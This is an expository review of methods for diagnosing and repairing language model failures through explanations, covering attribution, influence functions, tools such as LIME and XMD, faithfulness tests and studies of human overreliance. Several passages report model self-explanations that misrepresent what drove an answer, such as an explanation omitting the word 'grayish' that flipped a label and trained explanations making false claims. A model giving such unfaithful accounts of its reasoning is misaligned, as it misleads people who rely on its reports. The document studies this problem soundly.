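# Using explanations to find and correct language model failures with little human effort

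## What counts as a failure, an explanation and a correction?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to classify documents, answer questions and, with software tools attached, carry out tasks over many steps. Their mistakes often follow patterns, so someone who works out why a model fails on one input may be able to correct it on many others without reviewing each wrong answer or paying to retrain the model.

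Research on this idea began with much simpler systems. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed fifteen studies, the oldest from 2009, in which explanations of a text model helped people to give feedback for repairing it. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Only two of the fifteen worked with pre-trained language models. By 2026 models do some of this work themselves: they go through a failed run, name a cause and try a repair. Whoever does it, there are four steps:

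1. Find failures.
2. Explain them.
3. Correct them.
4. Check the result on held-out data, meaning examples that nobody used while developing the diagnosis or the correction.

### Failures and bugs

A failure is an output that is wrong by the standard of the task, which can be strict. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repaired the answers of question-answering agents that search Wikipedia, and they counted an answer as failed unless it matched the reference answer exactly. Some of these failures were right answers in the wrong form. These were the easiest to repair, and the system corrected 39.5% of them, compared with 20.1% of all failures.

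A bug is a lasting fault in the data, the training or the model that causes failures. This usage goes back to Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, who also counted faults in the inputs that a finished model receives. They planted a bug in an image classifier by pasting every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. Such a bug may cause no failures as long as birds keep appearing against the sky, but a picture of a dog against the sky would expose it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out a similar bug in text. In a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, some punctuation marks are more common under one topic because of its writers' habits, and classifiers use the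 punctuation as a clue to the topic.

One wrong answer is thus weak evidence of a bug, and a run of right answers is weak evidence that there is none. More telling is an error group, a set of inputs on which the model fails more often than usual. (The literature often says "slice".)

### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is a statement or score meant to show why a model gave an output or what a group of its failures has in common.

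The oldest kind of explanation in this line of work is the attribution, a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the output. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which a hypothetical classifier wrongly labels as positive. An attribution method gives each of the five words a score, and a high score for "handsome" would suggest that this word led to the positive label. Several methods can produce these scores, and their results may differ. Sun (2026) reviews them in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. One can delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes, compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's internal representation, fit a simple model that imitates the large one near this input, or average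 the word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.

A failure pattern describes in words what the inputs in an error group share. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied a small Llama model that judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 when asked in a chat format but answers correctly in a plain format. The failure pattern is "decimal comparisons in chat format". A developer can use it to predict where errors will occur, but it doesn't explain what causes them. With agents, the failures may instead share a kind of step. *AgentTether* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on simulated banking tasks and traced 78 of them to a wrong or missing tool action.

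An explanation can also be the model's own account of its answer. The model may write this account after answering, in which case the account cannot have helped produce the answer, or it may reason in writing first (a "chain of thought"). *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives an example from a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Inserting the word "grayish" moved the model from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% confidence in "entailment", but the explanation it then wrote did not mention the word.

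The last kind of explanation attributes an output to components inside the network. Sandoval traced the 9.11 error to attention heads, units that carry information between positions in the text, and repaired it by intervening on eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads in one layer, after finding that seven were not enough. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value, made to see whether the output changes. Other explanations of this kind use circuits, small parts of the network thought to be the mechanism behind one behaviour, or sparse autoencoder features, directions in the internal activity that a separately trained network identifies.

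### What a correction changes

Retraining runs the learning process again, on different data or with a different objective. A post hoc correction improves the outputs of an already trained model without doing so. Often the model stays frozen: its weights, the numbers it learned, remain as they were, and something around them changes, such as the prompt, the input, or a second model that accepts or overrides the answers. Some post hoc corrections do touch the weights. Developers can edit one weight matrix directly to replace a stored fact. (Madsen and colleagues also use "post hoc" for explanations, to mean those that somebody produces after training.)

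Hiding a misleading word from a frozen model leaves the faulty association in place, so it can still affect the output whenever the word isn't hidden. Retraining on cleaned data can remove the association, but it can also change any other weight in the model, so answers unrelated to the bug may change.

### A worked example

A classifier might give each word of a review a weight, add up the weights, and label the review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose a satisfied customer writes "Great dinner on Friday". The weight of "great" is +1.2, that of "Friday" is −1.5, and the other words have a weight of zero. The total is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the classifier labels the review negative.

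In a model this simple, the weights are the attribution. "Friday" stands out because a weekday is no reason to dislike a dinner. Perhaps many of the training reviews came from restaurants that are overcrowded at the end of the week. Without the word, the score becomes +1.2, which correctly marks the review as positive.

The attribution is a good diagnosis of this one review. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. The first condition holds exactly here, since deleting a word with a score of −1.5 raises the total by 1.5. In a large language model, the effect of "great" depends on whether "not" comes before it, so the scores of single words no longer add up to the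 total. Deleting a word may also produce a sentence unlike any in the training data, which the second condition is meant to rule out.

None of this shows that deleting "Friday" helps on other reviews. Somebody picked the word *because* it tipped this review, and after that the arithmetic guaranteed success on this review. Suppose another customer writes "Fine, but we waited an hour on Friday", with +0.4 for "fine" and zero for the rest. This customer is unhappy, and the original score of −1.1 gives the right label. Without "Friday" the score is +0.4 and the label is wrong. The dinner review is a fixed case, wrong before the correction and right after it. The second review is a broken case, the reverse. What the correction is worth depends on how many of each turn up in held-out data:

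change in accuracy = (fixed cases − broken cases) ÷ number of held-out reviews

If deleting the word fixes 14 reviews out of 1,000 and breaks 20, accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, even though the explanation of the first review was correct. The net change also doesn't show how many reviews were broken. Accuracy rises by 0.6 points whether a change fixes 20 reviews and breaks 14 or fixes 6 and breaks none, but the second change is much safer.

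In work on editing facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) scores an edit on the sentence it targets, on paraphrases of that sentence, and on neighbouring facts that should not change. For example, if an edit makes a model place Paris in another country, the model should do so when the sentence is reworded and should still place Marseille in France.

A model that failed once may also succeed by chance on a second try, without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restores a failed agent's simulated workplace to the moment before a suspect step, inserts a replacement action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It then repeats the process with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo, and subtracts the second success rate from the first. The best of thirteen diagnosing models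 gained 51.3 points over the placebo on 62 failed runs. Because all 62 runs had already failed, the test couldn't show whether the method would break successful ones. *Doctor-RAG* has the same limitation, since it selects failures by comparing each answer with the reference, which is impossible for a new question whose answer is unknown.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which match what actually produced the output. Earlier work had often blurred the two. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every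 highlight would misrepresent how the model worked.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot establish faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. One can remove the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes, or insert a word such as "grayish" and see whether the explanation includes it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Each test measures only part of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and called for judging the degree of faithfulness separately for each model, task and region of inputs.

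It is easy to settle for an explanation because it sounds plausible. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged how large a model's errors were. Some read an explanation written for the case they were judging, some read one written for a different case, and some read none. Both groups that read explanations felt more confident than the group that read none, but neither was measurably more accurate. The effect on confidence was borderline for the mismatched explanations.

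### When the explanation is false and the correction works

In the dinner review example, an engineer might blame the capital letters, thinking the classifier treats them as shouting, and convert every review to lower case. If the classifier has a weight for "Friday" but none for "friday", this removes the −1.5 and the review is classified as positive. The correction worked even though the theory was wrong, because it happened to stop the real cause from affecting the output.

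Something similar happens in experiments where the true cause is known. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simulated networks of twenty genes with one hidden fault, and asked them first to name the fault and then to restore the healthy state. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but named the fault in 55% of them. Changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it even if the agent never found it.

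A correct diagnosis still seems to help. Agents repairing cloud software in *SREGym* (2026) succeeded in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% after a wrong one. In *Doctor-RAG*, the repair rate was 22.1% when the diagnosis agreed with a stronger model's label and 10.5% when it did not. Both papers compare different cases, and failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair, so the diagnosis probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The 10.5% is also within the range achieved by rerunning the agent from scratch without a diagnosis, which repaired 6.9–16.6% of failures depending on the set-up.

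The best way to find out whether an explanation helped is to replace it with a meaningless one. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) did this with systems that answer questions about pictures. Researchers had improved these systems by training them to rely on the image regions that people considered important, but training them to rely on random regions improved them just as much. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applied a similar control to an edit inside a Llama model. The edit was meant to erase one cue and clearly changed the output, but an edit built the same way from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

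Conversely, an explanation can correctly identify where an error arises without showing how to correct it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) describes sign errors in mathematics that several layers of a network produce together. When an intervention changes only some of those layers, the others compensate.

Faithfulness matters even though false explanations can lead to working corrections, mostly because it helps predict what will happen on inputs that nobody has tried yet. The engineer with the theory about shouting would expect "Great dinner on Monday" to fail too, since it has just as many capitals. If "Monday" has no weight, that review scores +1.2 and is classified correctly. The same engineer would expect no trouble from "great dinner last fri", which has no capitals. If the classifier has also learned a weight of −1.5 for "fri", that review scores −0.3 and is misclassified,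 and converting it to lower case changes nothing. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for explanations that could in principle be proved wrong. That seems the right demand here, because an explanation that rules nothing out can't be used to predict where a correction will stop working.

### The human work

People contribute five kinds of work to this process. The dinner review needs all of them.

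| Kind of work | In the example |
|---|---|
| Labelling answers | A reader marks the review as positive, which is what makes −0.3 a failure |
| Writing explanations | Someone writes down that names of weekdays mislead the classifier |
| Checking explanations | Someone looks at the word scores and decides that "Friday" should not count |
| Designing the correction | Someone chooses between deleting "Friday", deleting all weekdays and retraining |
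| Checking for broken cases | Someone compares the labels of held-out reviews before and after |

The cost of an hour of human effort depends on who does the work. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish the developer, who trains the model and organises the repair, from the person who gives feedback, who may have to be a doctor if the data are medical records. They also warn that explanations of single predictions take a lot of checking, because each example has its own explanation.

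A method can also need little human effort while it runs because the work was done beforehand. No person labels anything while *Doctor-RAG* runs, but the system depends on reference answers that came with its datasets. *ReplayRCA* uses a program to check whether each refund is correct to the cent, but Canale and Soulis first had to build a simulated shop that made this check possible.

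## How do people repair a model by reading explanations?

People who could not build a model can sometimes help repair one by reading explanations of its outputs and telling engineers what looks wrong. The engineers then use this feedback to update the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this explanation-based human debugging. The two studies in their survey that worked with pretrained language models used BERT and RoBERTa only to classify text, not to write answers.

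### The newsgroup experiment

The survey's main example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their classifier decided whether a post came from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. Much of this success came from headers and author names. In a short companion paper with the same title, Ribeiro and colleagues show a post that the classifier judged by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each topic. It was right on 57.3% of these pages, not much better than chance.

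The explanations came from LIME, a method that needs no access to the inside of a model. LIME makes many variants of a post by deleting words at random and records the classifier's output for each one. It then gives each word a weight, so that adding up the weights of the words in a variant comes close to the classifier's output. The best weights are those that minimise

sum over all variants of: closeness to the original post × (classifier's output − sum of weights)²

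with a limit on how many words may have a weight at all. The weights are the attribution. The repair then went like this:

1. Ten workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk each looked at ten predictions, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that should not count.
2. The researchers removed each worker's marked words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers.
3. Five new workers inspected each of those classifiers in the same way, which gave fifty.
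4. A last round with five workers per classifier gave 250.

The workers were not machine learning experts and didn't know that the web pages existed, but accuracy on those pages improved with each round. The paper plots this improvement as curves and gives no final figure in the text. For comparison, a version of the classifier with many of the misleading words removed before the experiment scored 69.0% on the web pages, 11.7 points above the original.

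On held-out newsgroup posts, the same cleaned classifier scored 88.6%, down from 94.0%. An engineer who tested the correction only on more posts from the same newsgroups would have rejected it. The original classifier had probably relied on headers to get many of the newly misclassified posts right, so whether the loss matters depends on whether the texts in actual use will have headers.

A worker needed 3.6 minutes per round on average, so three rounds took just under eleven minutes. The researchers picked the posts one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation added the most important words not yet covered. Each path of three workers removed about 200 words with these posts. With randomly chosen posts, they removed 157 and the classifiers improved less. The eleven minutes do not include the time spent collecting the 1,638 web pages needed to measure the improvement.

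The explanations seem to have been more valuable for noticing this bug than for removing it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a remark by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh that simple preprocessing, such as deleting punctuation and blanking out names, would remove many of the bugs in these experiments. A script that strips headers might have achieved much of what the workers did. But researchers would first have to know they needed it, and according to Ribeiro and colleagues, many had unwittingly published classifiers with this problem.

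### Changing the parameters, the data or the training

If a reader points out that "Friday" should not count against a restaurant, as in the dinner review above, the quickest repair is to set the word's weight to zero. This direct change to the parameters needs no retraining, but it works only if a person can tell what a parameter stands for. Kulesza and colleagues let users adjust a bar chart of word scores that matched the parameters of a simple classifier. Smith-Renner and colleagues raised a word's weight by 20% for the class a user said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This gave good results, though nobody knows whether 20% is the best figure.

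Changing the training data works with any model, but the model must then be retrained. The engineer can delete "Friday" from the training reviews, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their marked words, or add positive reviews of Friday dinners, or correct wrong labels.

The engineer can also change the training process instead of the data, for example by penalising the model whenever its explanation gives "Friday" a high score. FIND, a system that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni built in 2020, shows people a word cloud for each feature that a neural network has learned. They say which features are irrelevant to the task, and the system switches those off and retrains the network with the rest.

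Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which of these routes suits which task or model. They also warn that repeating the loop may improve the predictions people look at in each round while making the model as a whole worse.

### Why explanations of single predictions cost so much labour

LIME produces local explanations, each of which covers one prediction. FIND's word clouds are global explanations, which describe the model as a whole. Of the fifteen surveyed studies, ten used only local explanations, two used only global ones, and three used both.

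A global explanation takes little effort to read, but a one-screen summary of a complex model leaves out most of the detail. FIND worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on the less obvious problem of getting a sentiment classifier to judge reviews of a different type of product.

Local explanations can show such details if the reader looks at the right examples. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted a bug by removing every negative sentence with the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. BERT, trained on the remaining sentences, learned to associate "movie" with the positive label. Its accuracy on test sentences with that word was 47.5%, about chance. The bug is easy to spot in the explanation of such a sentence, because "movie" is highlighted as a reason for the positive label. But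 fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain the word, so someone reading explanations in random order would have to read about 90 for a 95% chance of seeing one that does.

In most experiments, participants don't have to search for examples that reveal the bug. Idahl and colleagues point out that researchers often show only examples that contain the bug, which they can do because they planted it. An engineer with a real model can't select examples this way. Some of the surveyed studies reduce the work by explaining only wrong predictions, but that doesn't help with a bug that has so far produced right answers.

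### XMD

Most of these methods existed only as prototypes. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, packaged the whole loop as a free tool. The user supplies a classifier and its training data, and a web page shows either one example with its important words highlighted or a list of words ranked by their average importance. If a hate speech detector treats "muslims" as a sign of hate, the user clicks on the word and chooses "remove". XMD then retrains the model to minimise

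loss on the task + distance between the model's attributions and the user's

where loss is a measure of how wrong the model is, and the user's attribution is 0 for a removed word and 1 for an added one. A click in the ranked list applies to every example that contains the word, so it saves far more work than a click in a single example.

When XMD shows single examples, it includes only those the model labeled correctly. The attributions explain the model's label, while the user gives reasons for the correct label, so comparing them makes sense only when the two labels match. In this view, the user therefore reviews correct answers that the model may have reached for the wrong reasons.

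The table gives a sentiment classifier's accuracy, in percent, before and after such a repair. XMD can measure the distance between attributions by squared or absolute differences.

| Test data | Before | After, squared | After, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from the training source | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 89.1 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
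| Film reviews from another source | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of up to 18%, but the largest gain in its results is the 12.5 points in the last row. Results for hate speech were mixed. When XMD applied the penalty to misclassified examples and used squared differences, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 67.9% and from 67.2% to 70.3% on two outside datasets, but fell from 88.2% to 86.3% on a third. When it applied the penalty to correctly classified examples and used absolute differences, accuracy on the first dataset fell from 64.5% to 59.3%. Both versions were meant to make the model ignore the names of groups, so a sensible diagnosis did not guarantee a better model.

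The feedback in these accuracy tests came from an existing dataset in which people had marked the important words, and from a ready-made list of group names, not from live users. Real users took part only in a timing test, in which two graduate students needed about 60 seconds per example with XMD and about 110 seconds when they marked the important words without the model's help. Even with XMD, a thousand examples would take almost seventeen hours at that rate.

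### What readers of explanations miss

Repairs like these rely on a misleading cue showing up in the explanation and on the reader recognising it. Adebayo and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2020 with image classifiers. The first held for the network that had learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds. Fifteen attribution methods all gave weight to the planted background.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings under the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Most participants noticed that the maps for the classifier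 that relied on backgrounds did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels much more firmly, but mostly because of its predictions rather than the maps.

The maps could hardly have helped them there. In a separate test, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog training set and compared the attributions for the same picture when its label was right and when it was wrong. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This makes sense because an attribution marks the part of the picture that the model used, and a model can use the same part whether it has learned to call a dog a dog or a bird.

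In that study the researchers knew which cue they had planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. They tested attributions, concept scores (how much a concept chosen by a person matters to the model), and rankings of the most relevant training examples. None reliably exposed an unknown cue, least of all one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also raised false alarms about models that did not rely on the cue.

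*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues. It judges a method by comparing its explanations of models that rely on a cue with its explanations of models that don't. An engineer with a single suspect model usually has no clean one to compare it with, so a good score may be of little use in practice.

Ribeiro and colleagues got a better result in a small 2016 experiment. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. The words "Posting" and "Host" are just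 as conspicuous in a text about religion. A cue that looks reasonable, or one spread across many words, such as writing style, would be much harder to catch. The survey reports that people tend to comment on the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the others.

These experiments are hard to compare, because each team planted its own bugs. Idahl and colleagues therefore proposed a shared collection of models with known bugs, on which researchers could measure how often people find a bug and how quickly. They describe a planted cue by two numbers:

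coverage = examples with the cue ÷ all examples

productivity = the largest share of those examples that have the same label

Deleting the negative sentences gives "movie" a productivity of 100% and low coverage, which makes it a strong cue that readers rarely see. The model must also learn the cue, which researchers can check by testing the model on the original data, where its accuracy should drop. The cue should also look natural. One earlier dataset marked positive sentences by inserting the word "text", which produced "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". A reader would notice that without any explanation. The proposal didn't include a finished benchmark or a user trial, but its conditions are useful for checking the other studies. For instance, the newsgroup bug was natural, but nobody had to search for it.

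### Tracing a failure to training examples

Attributions may not reveal a wrong label, but the label is still there in the training data. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to this problem in 2017, are a way to find it. They estimate how a prediction would change if one particular example had been missing from the training data. One could find out exactly by removing the example and retraining, but doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. The estimate needs only the model that already exists:

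change in loss on the failed input ≈ (1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ t

Here n is the number of training examples. The vector t describes how the loss on the training example responds to small changes in each parameter, and g describes the same for the failed input. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. A negative result means the model would have done better on the failed input without this example. A person can then read the examples with the most negative values. For the dinner review, these would probably be complaints about Friday evenings.

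Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a spam classifier after flipping the labels of a random 10% of its training examples. Whenever the method led to an example with a wrong label, a program restored the true one. This would save a person from rereading the whole training set, but no person took part in the test. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list two later studies with the same design. Both also used a simple classifier and simulated feedback, whereas real checkers get tired and make mistakes. In 2021 Zylberajch and colleagues used influence functions on BERT with human participants, who rated how relevant the influential examples were. Readers may find this kind of explanation hard to understand. In an early email-sorting study by Stumpf and colleagues, people understood keywords and rules more easily than similar examples from the training data.

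A checker can recognise a wrong label by reading one example, but a misleading cue may appear only in correctly labelled examples. The film reviews containing "movie" were all labelled correctly, but the negative reviews containing the word were missing, and a checker couldn't discover that by reading any single review.

### An odd phrase in the training data of Tulu-3

Finding a pattern of this kind requires comparing thousands of examples, which software does better than people. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* on Tulu-3, a chat model made by training Llama-3.1-8B further on prompts paired with responses.

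The researchers fed 10,000 of these pairs into another language model. A sparse autoencoder then used that model's internal activity to tag each prompt and each response with concepts from a list of about 61,500. For combinations of a prompt concept and a response concept, the software measured how strongly the two went together compared with chance. Because there are almost 3.8 billion possible combinations, it set aside those with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", from which nobody would learn anything.

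One remaining link was between "math", "list" and "LaTeX" (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts and "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples behind it and found that many responses to mathematical prompts included "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data and asked for surprising correlations had not found this link.

A pattern in the data is harmless if the model doesn't learn it, so the researchers tested whether Tulu-3 had. They used a language model to write new prompts that varied in subject (mathematics or programming), in whether they had one part or several, and in whether they included a character in a little story. Tulu-3 produced the sentence, while the standard chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never did. The sentence was most likely to appear when a problem had several parts and a character, and it sometimes appeared in programming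 tasks of this form too. Tulu-3 had apparently associated the sentence with the form of the problem as well as with mathematics.

The sentence came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the training responses. It is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers wanted their model to learn it, and the sentence doesn't make any answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues report a diagnosis but no repair. An obvious repair would be to delete the sentence from the training responses, retrain, and rerun the same test prompts.

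The software saved people from reading 10,000 examples and from guessing beforehand what might be wrong with them, which is where the methods in Adebayo's 2022 study failed. In a trial with planted patterns, it also recovered odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, from ten texts hidden among 990 ordinary ones. People still had to look through the top pairs, choose which to pursue and design the test prompts. They also had to read the responses, because the tag "hope" alone could have meant many things.

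## Do explanations help people predict when a model will be wrong?

Most people who read a model's explanations are in no position to repair the model. They have an answer in front of them and must decide whether to rely on it. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, but many studies measure something else, such as whether readers liked it. Take the dinner review classifier again, and suppose it highlights "Friday" as its reason for calling a happy review negative. A reader of this explanation might

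- like it, because it is short and clear
- feel more confident of understanding the classifier
- predict correctly that "Great lunch on Friday" will also come out as negative
- make a better decision, by overruling the classifier on that review.

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful, and none of these qualities guarantees the others. In her thesis, Sun treats usefulness as separate from the other two and measures it by whether readers achieve what they set out to do.

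### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which a reader can predict a model's answer to a changed version of a question. The reader sees the original question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation, and then guesses what the same model will answer to the new version. The value of the explanation is

gain = % of answers predicted correctly with it − % predicted correctly without it

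If a model answers "no" to "Do all birds fly?" and explains that penguins can't, the explanation should make it easier to predict that the model will answer "yes" to "Do some birds fly?". The reader has to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong. To foresee a failure, the reader must also know the right answer.

Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers this test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They took 50 yes/no questions that call for some general knowledge and made seven changed versions of each. In the first phase, participants saw only GPT-4's answer to the original question. In the second, they also saw an explanation GPT-4 had written, either as reasoning before its answer or as a justification afterwards.

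With explanations, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table breaks this down by how the researchers changed the question.

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or broader term | 76 | 80 |
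| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| New version written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| New version written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| New version written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |

The first three changes often leave the question much as it was. Many participants predicted that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, and they were usually right without any explanation. Participants found it much harder to predict GPT-4's answer when the change reversed an assumption. In the paper's example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin becomes one about whether a president would go, if France had one instead of a king. On these questions participants did worse than chance, and explanations helped little.

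Participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. GPT-4's explanations seemed to help when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question. One participant read about programmes that provide free lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another participant was stuck because GPT-4 had written that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and the new question changed the conditions. Some explanations misled participants. When GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous. A convincing detail like this could lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

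Each row of the table covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six more correct predictions. If two equally skilled groups each made 700 predictions, their accuracy would often differ by two or three percentage points by chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to measure slight effects well. The explanations also came in the second phase, so practice may account for part of the rise in both accuracy and confidence. The study therefore can't distinguish a small benefit from none, although a large benefit seems unlikely. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, and the accuracy figures don't justify that increase.

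### When models do the predicting

Because human participants are expensive, researchers often ask a second language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth did this too, and the results were very different from those with people. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. These models could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A large gain for a model is therefore poor evidence that people would benefit.

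Even when models do the predicting, the results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped predict the later answers of every model tested. It also found signs that some of the useful information was unavailable to an outside observer, which would mean models have some self-knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models with five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and found no benefit from the models' ordinary explanations. After further training, the Qwen models wrote explanations that helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones. These explanations named specific changes that would supposedly alter the answer, but these claims were often wrong. The paper suggests that the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks.

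### Overreliance

People can err by rejecting a model's advice when it is right or by accepting it when it is wrong. Researchers call the second mistake overreliance. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), the standard reference on how explanations affect these mistakes, found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is a serious problem for catching failures by reading explanations, because the explanation of a wrong answer usually argues for that answer.

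Later work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations that pointed to input features with ones that showed similar examples. With feature explanations, people relied too much on the AI and did no better at the task than without it. With examples, people relied less on wrong predictions, and together with the AI they did better than either did alone.

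Another idea is to give the reader arguments for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers (four right and four wrong) from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25.

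| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |

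Overreliance, or accepting wrong answers, was lowest when people saw arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over seeing no explanation is about seven judgements. The paper's abstract says only arguments on both sides really improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers, yet people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements. The full reasoning didn't increase overreliance either. People who saw it accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw the answer alone. The one-sided argument fits Bansal's finding better, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8.

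The benefit also seems to depend on what the reader knows. People who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged correctly 64.0% of the time when they saw arguments on both sides, compared with 47.4% when they saw only the answer. Those who said they already knew the solution did best with only the answer, judging correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% when they saw arguments on both sides. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that someone who can check an answer directly gains little from reading arguments against it.

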